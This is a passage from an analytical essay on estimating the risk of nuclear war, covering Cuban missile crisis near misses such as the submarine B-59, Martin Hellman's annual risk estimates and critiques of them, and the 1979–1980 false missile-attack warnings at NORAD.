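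Soviet MiG fighters had taken off to intercept Maultsby, and American F-102s went up to bring him home. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual conventional ones. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan concluded that the only remaining control over these weapons was the discipline of the individual pilots. The MiGs never reached Maultsby or the F-102s, so no American pilot had to decide whether to fire a nuclear missile. Washington learned of the intrusion that day, but the crisis meetings were not about the interceptors' weapons.

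Good judgment played a much smaller part in this escape than in Kennedy's decision about Anderson. But war would still have required the fighters to meet, a pilot to fire a nuclear missile at an aircraft, and Moscow to treat the explosion as the start of a war.

### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on October 1, each carrying a nuclear torpedo with about the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Lewis and colleagues say each submarine had three such torpedoes, but the Soviet plan was for one. The US Navy, unaware of the nuclear torpedoes, tracked the submarines and dropped practice depth charges, about the size of hand grenades, as signals to make them surface. The United States had sent Moscow a description of these signals on October 24, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet captains said they never received it.

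On October 27, 1962, American ships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59. The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, which the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published in a 2002 book, describes nearly flat batteries, temperatures of at least 45°C and men fainting from bad air. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, and after about four hours of explosions he ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!"

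In the most famous version of the story, Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, then prevented a nuclear war by refusing his consent. Baum and colleagues cite Mozgovoi for this version, but they also give a reading they credit to the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, in which the submarine was never close to firing.

The accounts conflict less once their sources are considered. Orlov's account in Mozgovoi's book contains no refusal. In it, Savitsky controls his anger, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. The "never close" judgment comes from an interview with the submarine's communications officer, who thought that an accident was a real danger but a deliberate launch was not. This officer may well have been Orlov, since *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) attributes the same opinion to him. Savranskaya's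 own conclusion was more worrying. The abstract of her 2005 article, *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, suggests that conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

Orlov and Arkhipov also disagree about when the danger came. Orlov says it came while the boat was underwater, but Arkhipov said it came after the boat had surfaced, in a 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, blinded the men on it with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells past the boat. Arkhipov said that the captain could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that once the boat was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been aiming at it. He did not mention an order to ready the nuclear torpedo or any role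 of his own in calming the captain.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third account in 2012. In his version, Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

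None of these witnesses is ideal. Ketov was not on board, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he was angry about the 1995 newspaper article by Mozgovoi that first revealed the incident, which he regarded as an attempt to defame Soviet commanders. Burr and Blanton add that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, although Ketov later said that Savitsky had. The captains' own draft report from December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive (2022) takes this omission as a sign that they meant to keep the incident secret, but one would also expect it if nothing much had happened.

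Even the rules for firing the nuclear torpedoes are uncertain. Lewis and colleagues report that B-59 needed the agreement of three senior officers, while the other boats needed only two. On one of those boats, B-130, the captain ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the weapon warned the captain that arming it required permission from headquarters.

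Hellman puts the chance of a launch from B-59 at around 25%, assuming that two officers had to agree and that each had an even chance of wanting to fire. If three officers had to agree and each had a two-thirds chance, the result is 30%. Both figures treat the officers' decisions as independent, although the men were in the same overheated boat hearing the same explosions. The figure would be 50% if two officers each had an even chance but always agreed, and close to zero if Arkhipov could nearly always dissuade Savitsky.

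Most likely, an exhausted captain called for the torpedo and the people around him calmed him within minutes. That is a serious near miss, but further from a launch than the story of a single veto suggests. A launch would not have led automatically to a general nuclear war, although Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons. US carriers had nuclear depth charges on board.

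### The odds the participants gave

Men who took part in the same meetings judged the danger differently. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, quotes him as putting the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

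Part of the gap may exist because Kennedy was talking about war in general, and a war over Cuba could have remained conventional. If such a war had a one in ten chance of becoming nuclear, his odds would imply a 3% to 5% chance of nuclear war, which is much closer to Bundy's figure but still several times higher.

The three men were also missing different amounts of information. Kennedy died in 1963 without learning about the battlefield weapons or B-59's torpedo. Bennett finds Kennedy's odds roughly in line with the danger on B-59, but this is a coincidence unless Kennedy was allowing for unknown dangers in general. He may have been, since he had recently read Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began. Dillon's remark appeared in a 1989 book, three years before the battlefield weapons became public and six years before the first article about B-59. Bundy died in 1996, after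 a Russian newspaper had published the B-59 story but before it attracted wide attention.

Bundy and Dillon had watched Kennedy hold back, which gave them good evidence of what he would do but little evidence of what a submarine captain who could not reach Moscow would do. Their low estimates are therefore more believable for a deliberate attack than for the crisis as a whole. Some of the facts Washington did not know at the time were reassuring, such as Moscow's order restricting the battlefield weapons and the three-officer rule on B-59, if there was one. To me, the later disclosures make one in 100 look too low, but they do not show that one in three was right.

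### Which later crises compare

Hellman counts the Cuban missile crisis as the only major crisis since 1955, though he notes that some would add Berlin in 1961, when Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie. His estimate of the yearly risk depends on this count. He also thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk between 1955 and 2021.

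The later U.S.-Soviet crisis most like the one in 1962 came in October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. The Soviet Union threatened to send troops to Egypt, and the United States put its forces on a higher alert, DEFCON 3. Baum and colleagues say the alert was meant to deter the Soviet move and that the United States did not intend to use nuclear weapons. They know of only one minor incident during the alert that could have caused accidental escalation. Israel's actions may have been more dangerous. According to an early report, Prime Minister Golda Meir authorized the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons. According to later eyewitness testimony, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a demonstration explosion and Meir refused. American and Soviet forces did not fire on each other, and the 1973 crisis looks much less dangerous than the one in 1962.

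In September 2022, as Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin threatened to use every means available to defend what he called Russian territory. President Biden compared the danger to that of the Cuban missile crisis, and forecasters began estimating the risk. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in autumn 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. But American officials said at the time that they saw no sign of Russia preparing to do so.

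The closest precedents for the war in Ukraine are the wars in Korea and Vietnam, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Bennett finds that leaders have often considered using nuclear weapons most seriously when they were doing badly in a costly conventional war against an opponent without them. In 2022, the feared trigger for Russian nuclear use was a sudden collapse of the Russian army, perhaps around the city of Kherson. Russia withdrew from Kherson in good order that November, so nobody knows what Putin would have done after a rout.

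In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other directly. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan. The two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft before a ceasefire on May 10. That day, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defense minister then denied that one was taking place. The conflicting statements may have been a nuclear signal or the result of confusion.

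It is still unclear whether Pakistan prepared to use nuclear weapons during the 1999 Kargil war with India. Lewis and colleagues include the war among their cases of near nuclear use, and Baum and colleagues cite them for the claim that Pakistan took nuclear weapons out of storage. But Pervez Musharraf, who led Pakistan's army during the war, later wrote that the country's nuclear delivery system was not operational at the time.

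On public evidence, none of these crises had as many separate paths to nuclear use open at once as Cuba did. But Bennett points out that most known close calls involve the United States partly because it has declassified the most documents, and that much less is known about India, Pakistan, China, Israel and North Korea. In October 1963, an analyst in Washington would have known nothing about B-59 or the battlefield weapons in Cuba. Anyone ranking the crises of 2022 and 2025 today may also lack important facts.

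### What a case history can establish

Historians can often find out how far events went along a chain that could have ended in war. They can show that the warheads were in Cuba, that the F-102s carried nuclear missiles and that Kennedy dropped an agreed plan to retaliate. They can also find standing orders and contingency plans, which indicate what people were supposed to do next.

The escalation probability is much harder to estimate, because it depends on choices that nobody had to make. Bennett asks whether one dissenter among three officers on B-59 means that the odds of nuclear use were one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. Nobody could learn this from documents or rerun October 27 to find out. Bennett concludes that case studies can give some sense of how large past risks were, but not precise estimates.

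Evidence about one path also may not apply to another. Kennedy's restraint after Anderson's death is a reason to think he would have been cautious after a nuclear torpedo attack, but that attack could have sunk a ship and killed many more people. The paths were also connected. A torpedo from B-59 would have strengthened the case for invading Cuba, where the battlefield weapons were deployed, so adding up the four risks as if they were independent would miss part of the danger.

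New documents may still settle some of the facts. In May 2022, Russia's defense ministry declassified planning papers on the Cuban deployment, which the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* makes available in English. The records of the submarine operation remain closed. They might show whether Savitsky gave the order, but not whether he would have gone through with it.

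## Hellman's estimate from the rate of major crises

Hellman handles the unknown escalation probability by giving it a range and multiplying that range by something historians can count, the number of major crises. If such crises occur at a rate of *r* per year, and each has a probability *q* of ending in nuclear war, the annual probability of a war that starts this way is roughly

r × q

In 2008 Hellman broke this product into steps and worked out a range. More recently he has used it to argue that the risk cannot be as low as 0.1% a year.

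### The 2008 calculation

Hellman's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) included a preliminary estimate based on only one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2012) took a Stanford class through the same calculation. The accident chain has four steps: an event occurs that could start a Cuban crisis, the event starts one, somebody uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting grows into full-scale nuclear war.

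For the first step, Hellman found three such events in fifty years, or 6% a year:

- The United States began placing nuclear missiles in Turkey in 1961.
- President Reagan threatened in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, to stop a suspected flow of arms to rebels in El Salvador.
- American plans for missile defenses in Eastern Europe led Russian officers in 2008 to talk of basing bombers in Cuba.

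Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so Hellman put the second step at one in three.

Hellman had no past events to count for the last two steps. For the third, he started from the odds given by participants in the 1962 crisis, which ranged from Bundy's 1% to Kennedy's 50%. He raised the bottom of the range to 10% because Bundy had not known about the Soviet torpedoes and battlefield weapons. He used 10% to 50% again for the fourth step. Kennedy's estimate may already have referred to full-scale war, in which case the fourth step discounts the danger twice, but Hellman used this range because he did not want to seem alarmist.

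| Step | Probability | Annual probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| An event could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | 6% |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

Other writers quote each of the last two results as Hellman's estimate. Scouras lists 0.2% to 1%, the range for any nuclear use, while Hellman summarized the paper with 0.02% to 0.5%, the range for full-scale war.

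In a 2021 chapter, Hellman recalled having used 0.01 to 0.5, or 1% to 50%, for the third step. This looks like a slip, since a 1% chance of nuclear use, which matches Bundy's odds, would make the bottom of the final range ten times lower, at 0.002%. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (Blackman, 2009), a Stanford article about the work, also gives 10% to 50%.

Together, the first two steps give only the rate of one crisis in fifty years, because the number of possible triggers cancels out. Hellman multiplies three possible triggers in fifty years by one crisis per three possible triggers. If he had found thirty possible triggers instead, the first factor would have been ten times larger and the second ten times smaller, so the result would have been the same.

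### From Cuba to every other cause

Hellman calls the 2008 range a lower bound because a nuclear war could also start in other ways, for example over Georgia or after an act of nuclear terrorism. But he doesn't add up the risks from these other causes in either his summary or his class handout. For the total probability of full-scale war to be 1% a year, they would have to contribute as much as Cuba does if Cuba's share is 0.5%, and 49 times as much if it is 0.02%. He reached the 1% figure later, by a separate argument.

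The Cuban figure is also doubtful as a lower bound, because Hellman chose Cuba knowing that the worst crisis had happened there. An analyst who had picked one trouble spot in 1960 might well have picked Berlin and counted no crisis as severe as the one in 1962. When Hellman later counted major crises anywhere in the world, he still found only one, so his worldwide rate (one in 66 years) is lower than his earlier rate for Cuba alone (one in 50). Other places surely add some risk, but his count includes no second major crisis from which to estimate how much.

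### What the Concorde's punctured tanks could have shown

The Concorde illustrates how much partial failures can add to the information in a clean record. Before the crash in 2000, the fleet had made about 84,000 flights. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length is compatible with as many as 36 crashes per million flights. The Boeing 737's loss rate was about one aircraft per million flights or lower, depending on the version. The clean record therefore could not show whether the Concorde was as safe as a 737 or more than thirty times as dangerous.

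The partial failures could have narrowed the estimate of the Concorde's crash risk. The official accident report, which Hellman cites, lists 57 tire failures, six of which punctured a fuel tank. Six punctures in 84,000 flights is about 71 per million. For the Concorde to lose only one aircraft per million flights, no more than about one puncture in 70 could end in a crash. Engineers could have checked that proportion against other aircraft, adjusting for the Concorde's airflow and nearby ignition sources.

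The same reasoning applies to nuclear war, but Hellman has only one major crisis to work from, compared with 57 tire failures and six punctures. For the steps that have never occurred, he proposes several substitutes for direct data, including the failure of deterrence before the First World War and the results of war games. In 2018, General John Hyten, who then led US Strategic Command, described one game that ended in global nuclear war.

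War games can reveal unnoticed paths to escalation, but they are a poor basis for estimating the probability of escalation. The players know that nobody will die, and the organizers may choose a scenario because it is likely to escalate. Hellman wants the government to declassify more results, which would at least show how often the games end in escalation.

### Between 10% and 0.1% a year

By 2020 Hellman had stopped multiplying the steps together to get an initial estimate. He credits Scouras with persuading him that a simpler argument, accurate only to a factor of ten, was more appropriate for the time being, and with warning that biases could easily distort a detailed analysis. In the 2021 chapter, Hellman explains that he also merged the first two steps into a single rate of major crises, since fewer parameters leave less room for error or unconscious bias. He had previously chosen low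 figures for fear of sounding alarmist, and he says he no longer does so. For later work, he would like experts to supply full probability distributions instead of simple ranges.

In the new argument, Hellman rejects 10% a year as too high and another value as too low. At 10%, the chance of getting through the 66 years from 1955 to 2021 without a nuclear war would have been about one in 1,000. Hellman calls such luck rare but not miraculous, and mentions a former senior defense official in the Trump administration who would not rule out 10%.

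Hellman argues that if the risk were 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before civilization faced a significant probability of destruction. With one major crisis every 66 years, that period would contain about fifteen. Given what nearly happened in 1962, he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war, so 0.1% is too low. That leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten, which he takes to cover anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

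Hellman and Cerf (2021), in *An existential discussion*, presented this estimate to readers of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Vinton Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols, argued for describing the danger qualitatively, while Hellman argued for numbers. William Perry, a former defense secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, has endorsed the 1% figure. Hellman also informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that 10% seemed too high and 0.1% too low. Their agreement makes the argument persuasive, but it is hardly independent evidence, because they were judging the same history.

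### How the war in Ukraine changed the estimate

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) kept his estimate at 1% a year for the period from about 1990 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He compared this risk to a worldwide game of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers and one pull of the trigger every fifteen years. He raised the estimate to about 1% a month for the war in Ukraine, or one pull a year.

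Hellman had several reasons to think the risk had risen. American intelligence had helped Ukraine sink the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet and kill Russian generals. Perry thought the use of a single nuclear weapon was more likely than it had been in 1962. Prominent Americans were already recommending conventional attacks on Russian forces if Russia did use one. These are good reasons, but none of them implies a tenfold increase, which Hellman presents as a judgment.

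The absence of a major nuclear war since then does little to test the estimate. At a risk of 1% a month, the chance of avoiding a major nuclear war during the first three years of the war was 70%, and at 0.1% a month it was 96%. Hellman thought 10% a month might also be arguable, but the chance would then have been only about 2%.

### Putting numbers on the crises

The upper limit in Hellman's argument is safe. The decades without nuclear use already give a tighter one, about 3.6% a year. The lower limit depends on the escalation probability, which he leaves unstated in the 2021 chapter. Filling it in shows how much it matters:

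| Chance that a major crisis ends in nuclear war | Annual probability, at one crisis in 66 years | Chance of war in fifteen crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.015% | 14% |
| 4.5% | 0.07% | 50% |
| 10% (Hellman's minimum in 2022) | 0.15% | 79% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% | Over 99% |
| 50% (Kennedy's upper figure) | 0.8% | Over 99% |

Hellman's claim that fifteen crises would probably bring a nuclear war is true only if each crisis has at least about a 4.5% chance of ending in one. With Bundy's odds, the world would have an 86% chance of avoiding nuclear war in all fifteen.

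Even a 4.5% chance of war per crisis is not quite enough to reject an annual risk of 0.1%, because that annual risk gives a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war in a thousand years, and a 10% chance within about 105 years. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% a year should therefore expect that one of the fifteen crises will probably end in war. To push the annual risk above 0.1%, each crisis would need more than about a 6.6% chance of ending in war (one in fifteen). Hellman had warned his students in 2012 that a "1,000 year time horizon" was not a prediction of surviving for 1,000 years, but the later argument does not account for this.

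A lower limit of one in fifteen is still fairly low, given how many separate ways nuclear weapons could have been used in 1962. Hellman concluded in 2022 that humanity "would not have much chance" of surviving ten such crises, and put the risk of each at more than 10%. Anyone who finds his estimate reasonable should also accept the lower limit.

With one major crisis in 66 years, an annual risk of 1% would require two in three such crises to end in nuclear war, which is higher than Kennedy's highest odds. The bottom of Hellman's range, 0.3%, would require about one in five. Kennedy's odds imply an annual risk within the range, near its lower end, but he may have been talking about war in general. At Hellman's own minimum of 10% per crisis, the risk from major crises is about 0.15% a year, half the bottom of his range. The rest of the risk in his estimate would have to come from more frequent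 crises, from lesser ones, or from wars that begin without a crisis.

### One crisis as a sample

The rate of crises is also uncertain. With one event in 66 years, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one crisis in about 2,600 years to one in about 12 years. Even if everyone agreed that each crisis had a 10% chance of escalating, the annual risk could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.8%.

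Counting Berlin in 1961 as a second major crisis would double the rate and every annual figure in the table. But a longer list would probably include milder crises, which would lower the average probability of escalation, so the estimated annual risk might hardly change.

Hellman's main answer is to include lesser crises and ask experts how likely each was to become a major one. One example is from Kosovo in June 1999, when the American general Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, ordered the British general Mike Jackson to take action at Pristina airport. Jackson feared a fight with Russian troops there and refused, telling Clark he was not going to start the Third World War for him. Hellman estimates a roughly 50% chance that another officer in Jackson's place would have obeyed, since one of the two generals favored the action.

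Two officers are a very small sample, and they are not comparable, because Clark gave the order and Jackson would have had to carry it out. Hellman also thinks Clark was probably right that the Russians would back down. The example still shows how lesser crises could help. Whether another officer would have obeyed is a narrower question than whether a crisis would have ended in nuclear war, and researchers could ask it of many officers.

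### Whether 1962 still applies

Scouras doubts that even an accurate assessment of the Cuban crisis would help much in estimating future risks. Since 1962, Washington and Moscow have set up a hotline and put better safeguards on their weapons, and their leaders have been able to learn from the crisis. Scouras also describes the published estimates of nuclear risk as either intuitive or based on "simple, perhaps simplistic, analysis".

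One version of this objection is that much will change in 1,000 years. Hellman replies that he uses that period only to make a current annual rate easier to picture, much as a driver can be going 60 miles an hour without driving for an hour. This is correct, but it does not show that the rate of crises since 1955, or the danger of the one in 1962, still holds today.

Hellman addresses that problem in the class handout, noting that events that could cause a Cuban crisis kept occurring about every twenty years, including after the Cold War. In 2008 an American general told the Senate that Russian bombers in Cuba would cross "a red line", the kind of public commitment that had limited Kennedy's options. On safeguards, Hellman cites Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who recalled that the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missile locks to all zeros and did not properly activate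 the locks until 1977.

Some changes may have made a crisis more dangerous. Kennedy's adviser George Ball later said that a decision in the first 48 hours would almost certainly have been the wrong one, and Hellman doubts that the press would now hold such a story for a week. Hellman suspects that the odds of a major crisis turning nuclear have changed little overall.

The long gap after 1962 doesn't show whether major crises have become rarer, either. If they still came at a rate of one in 66 years, the chance of seeing none from 1963 through 2021 would be about 41%, so the gap is no reason to think the rate has fallen. But a long gap would also be expected if it had.

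### Why the answer comes out at 1%

Rejecting 10% and 0.1% leaves every value in between possible and does not by itself favor 1%. Hellman's 1% stands out only because he considers powers of ten and it is the middle one. The midpoint also depends on the limits chosen. If the upper limit were 3.6%, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be 0.6%. If the lower limit were 0.01%, because someone gave more weight to Bundy's odds, the midpoint would be about 0.3%.

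Hellman defends his estimate by arguing that the exact figure matters less than whether the risk is acceptable. He notes that modern nuclear power plants have a design target of at most one catastrophic failure in a million years. Even with Bundy's odds, one crisis in 66 years gives an annual risk of nuclear war 150 times as high. That risk is also 15 times the limit of one in 100,000 a year that a 1955 US Army report proposed for the accidental explosion of a single hydrogen bomb on American soil.

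This is the strongest part of Hellman's case, because it holds even if most of the objections to the 1% figure are right. But his comparison with power plants leaves out the risk of the alternative. A town that turns down a nuclear plant has no risk from that plant, while a country that gave up nuclear deterrence would still face some risk of war, possibly a higher one.

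## How close false warnings of attack came to a launch

Hellman's estimate starts from crises, but a false alarm could also start an inadvertent nuclear war when there is no crisis. From 1977 to 1983, American officers met about a thousand times to assess signals that might have been missiles heading for North America. None of these signals led to a conference with the president, though the military mobilized aircraft and crews in response to a few.

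### From a sensor to a president

In 1980 the United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust shortly after launch, and ground-based radars, which detected the missile itself some minutes later. A reflection of sunlight might cause a false warning from a satellite but should not cause one from a radar.

All the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to these three posts, so officers there could check what NORAD told them.

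Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, describe three conferences through which a warning could rise:

- In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four command posts compare their data.
- In a threat assessment conference, more senior people join, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they can order steps to protect the forces.
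- In a missile attack conference, the president joins.

All this has to happen quickly. A missile from the Soviet Union would take 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine off the American coast about 9 to 12. In a master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh (1985) estimated that the second kind of sensor would confirm a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it happened. Carrying out an order to fire back would take another 3 to 6 minutes.

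### One kind of sensor or two

A president could save time by launching when only one of the two kinds of sensor has detected an attack. Marsh and Barrett's group use "launch on warning" only for this, and "launch under attack" for waiting until both kinds have detected one. In both cases, the president launches before the enemy's warheads land.

In the appendix to their 2013 paper, Barrett and colleagues estimate how many minutes leaders would have for a decision before an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated response. The table shows their best guesses, with the range in parentheses.

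| Apparent attack | Acting on one kind of sensor | Waiting for both |
|---|---|---|
| On the US, by land-based missiles | 20 (15 to 25.5) | 15 (8 to 22.5) |
| On the US, by submarine missiles | 3 (0 to 5.5) | 0 (0 to 2.5) |
| On Russia, by land-based missiles | 16 (9 to 23) | 11 (2 to 20) |
| On Russia, by submarine missiles | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

Waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes if the missiles come from another continent, and probably all the available time if they come from a submarine near the American coast. Leaders who run out of time still don't have to fire, because they can also rely on a second strike.

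Taking the extra minutes to check a second kind of sensor greatly reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year across both kinds of sensor, with all alarms independent. Two alarms would then overlap for long enough to pass as a single attack only about once in 19,000 years. A president willing to act on one kind of sensor alone could face a convincing false alarm after about a year.

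The 19,000-year estimate is too reassuring, for two reasons. First, a fault in the computers and links behind the sensors can put a false attack on the screens even when no sensor has given a false reading, and the best-known American false alarms began that way. Second, the rule was weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and that any two of these were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence in an attack. Blair added that in a crisis NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

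### Seven years of American counts

Marsh obtained these figures from NORAD:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

There were no missile attack conferences. Nearly thirty years later, Barrett and colleagues still relied on data from these seven years because they found little else that was public.

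Marsh attributes the almost sixfold rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise doesn't show that the system was getting worse. The fall in threat assessments to zero is also hard to interpret, because NORAD had changed its procedure. After 1980 its commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site had detected nothing, whereas earlier commanders had gone on to the next conference.

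The counts also leave out cases in which computers or communications equipment sent out false information. Hart and Goldwater were told that this happened perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no record of such errors before June 1980.

There were 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessments, or about one assessment for every 170 conferences. None of the six assessments reached the president, but this is weak evidence of how often one would. Even if 39% of threat assessments normally reached the president, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of six did, which is the cutoff used earlier for the record without use.

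The known causes of these six alarms varied. A computer error in one radar system caused the June 1978 alarm, and NORAD found the error within seven minutes, according to *Daily Report Item* (1978), a memo by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In March 1980 the Soviet Union did launch four submarine missiles, for troop training, and the projected path of one included Alaska and the tip of Oregon.

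On October 3, 1979, a radar on the West Coast mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. Odom was on the call at four in the morning and heard NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system. He told Brzezinski the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer in the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

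### Test data on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The attack was simulated by software for testing NORAD's computers, which had somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that somebody at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

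The alarm led to a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After six minutes, the satellites had still not confirmed an attack.

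The most frightening story about this alarm comes from the former CIA director Robert Gates, who said he heard it from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, called back to report 2,200, and called again to say it was a false alarm one minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned Carter. Some of these details better fit the alarm of June 3, 1980, which began in the middle of the night and showed 200 missiles and then 2,020 on screens. Gates may have merged the two events, so his story is poor evidence of how close the November alarm came to reaching the president.

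The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". One of the US government's own advisers considered its reply gratuitously insulting. NORAD did fix the immediate problem. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by congressional auditors, describes a separate facility that NORAD built so that test data could not enter the live system again.

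### The chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. The messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty computer chip worth less than fifty cents began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own officers could not see the error.

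In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, uses declassified documents to reconstruct the false alarm of June 3, 1980. At 2:25 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, the screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterward 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

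The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference at 2:39 and a threat assessment conference at 2:49. The second conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. NORAD formally ruled out an attack at 2:54, and SAC ended its alert four minutes later.

Officers told the Senate's investigators that they had recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors.

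Podvig is less impressed by the officers' response. They could see on the direct feeds that no attack was under way, and NORAD had told them so, yet the incident lasted 33 minutes. The senators say the threat assessment conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and thinks the officers were following checklists that gave them no option to distrust the display. The error returned on June 6, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had dismissed the alarm.

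Both judgments can be right. Starting engines is reversible, and no one had begun the separate steps that lead to a launch. But people following the checklists kept acting on a warning they no longer believed, which would have mattered more if something else had gone wrong at the same time. Scott Sagan has pointed out that a Soviet missile test during the alarm, or serious political tension, could have made officers more nervous. The Soviet training launches that caused a separate threat assessment had taken place less than three months earlier.

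NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warnings should be compared with the direct feeds before the crews were alerted. Podvig doubts that such comparisons would work as well if a sophisticated AI system had produced the random numbers. A call to NORAD might not settle whether the warning was real if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

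### Petrov and the people above him

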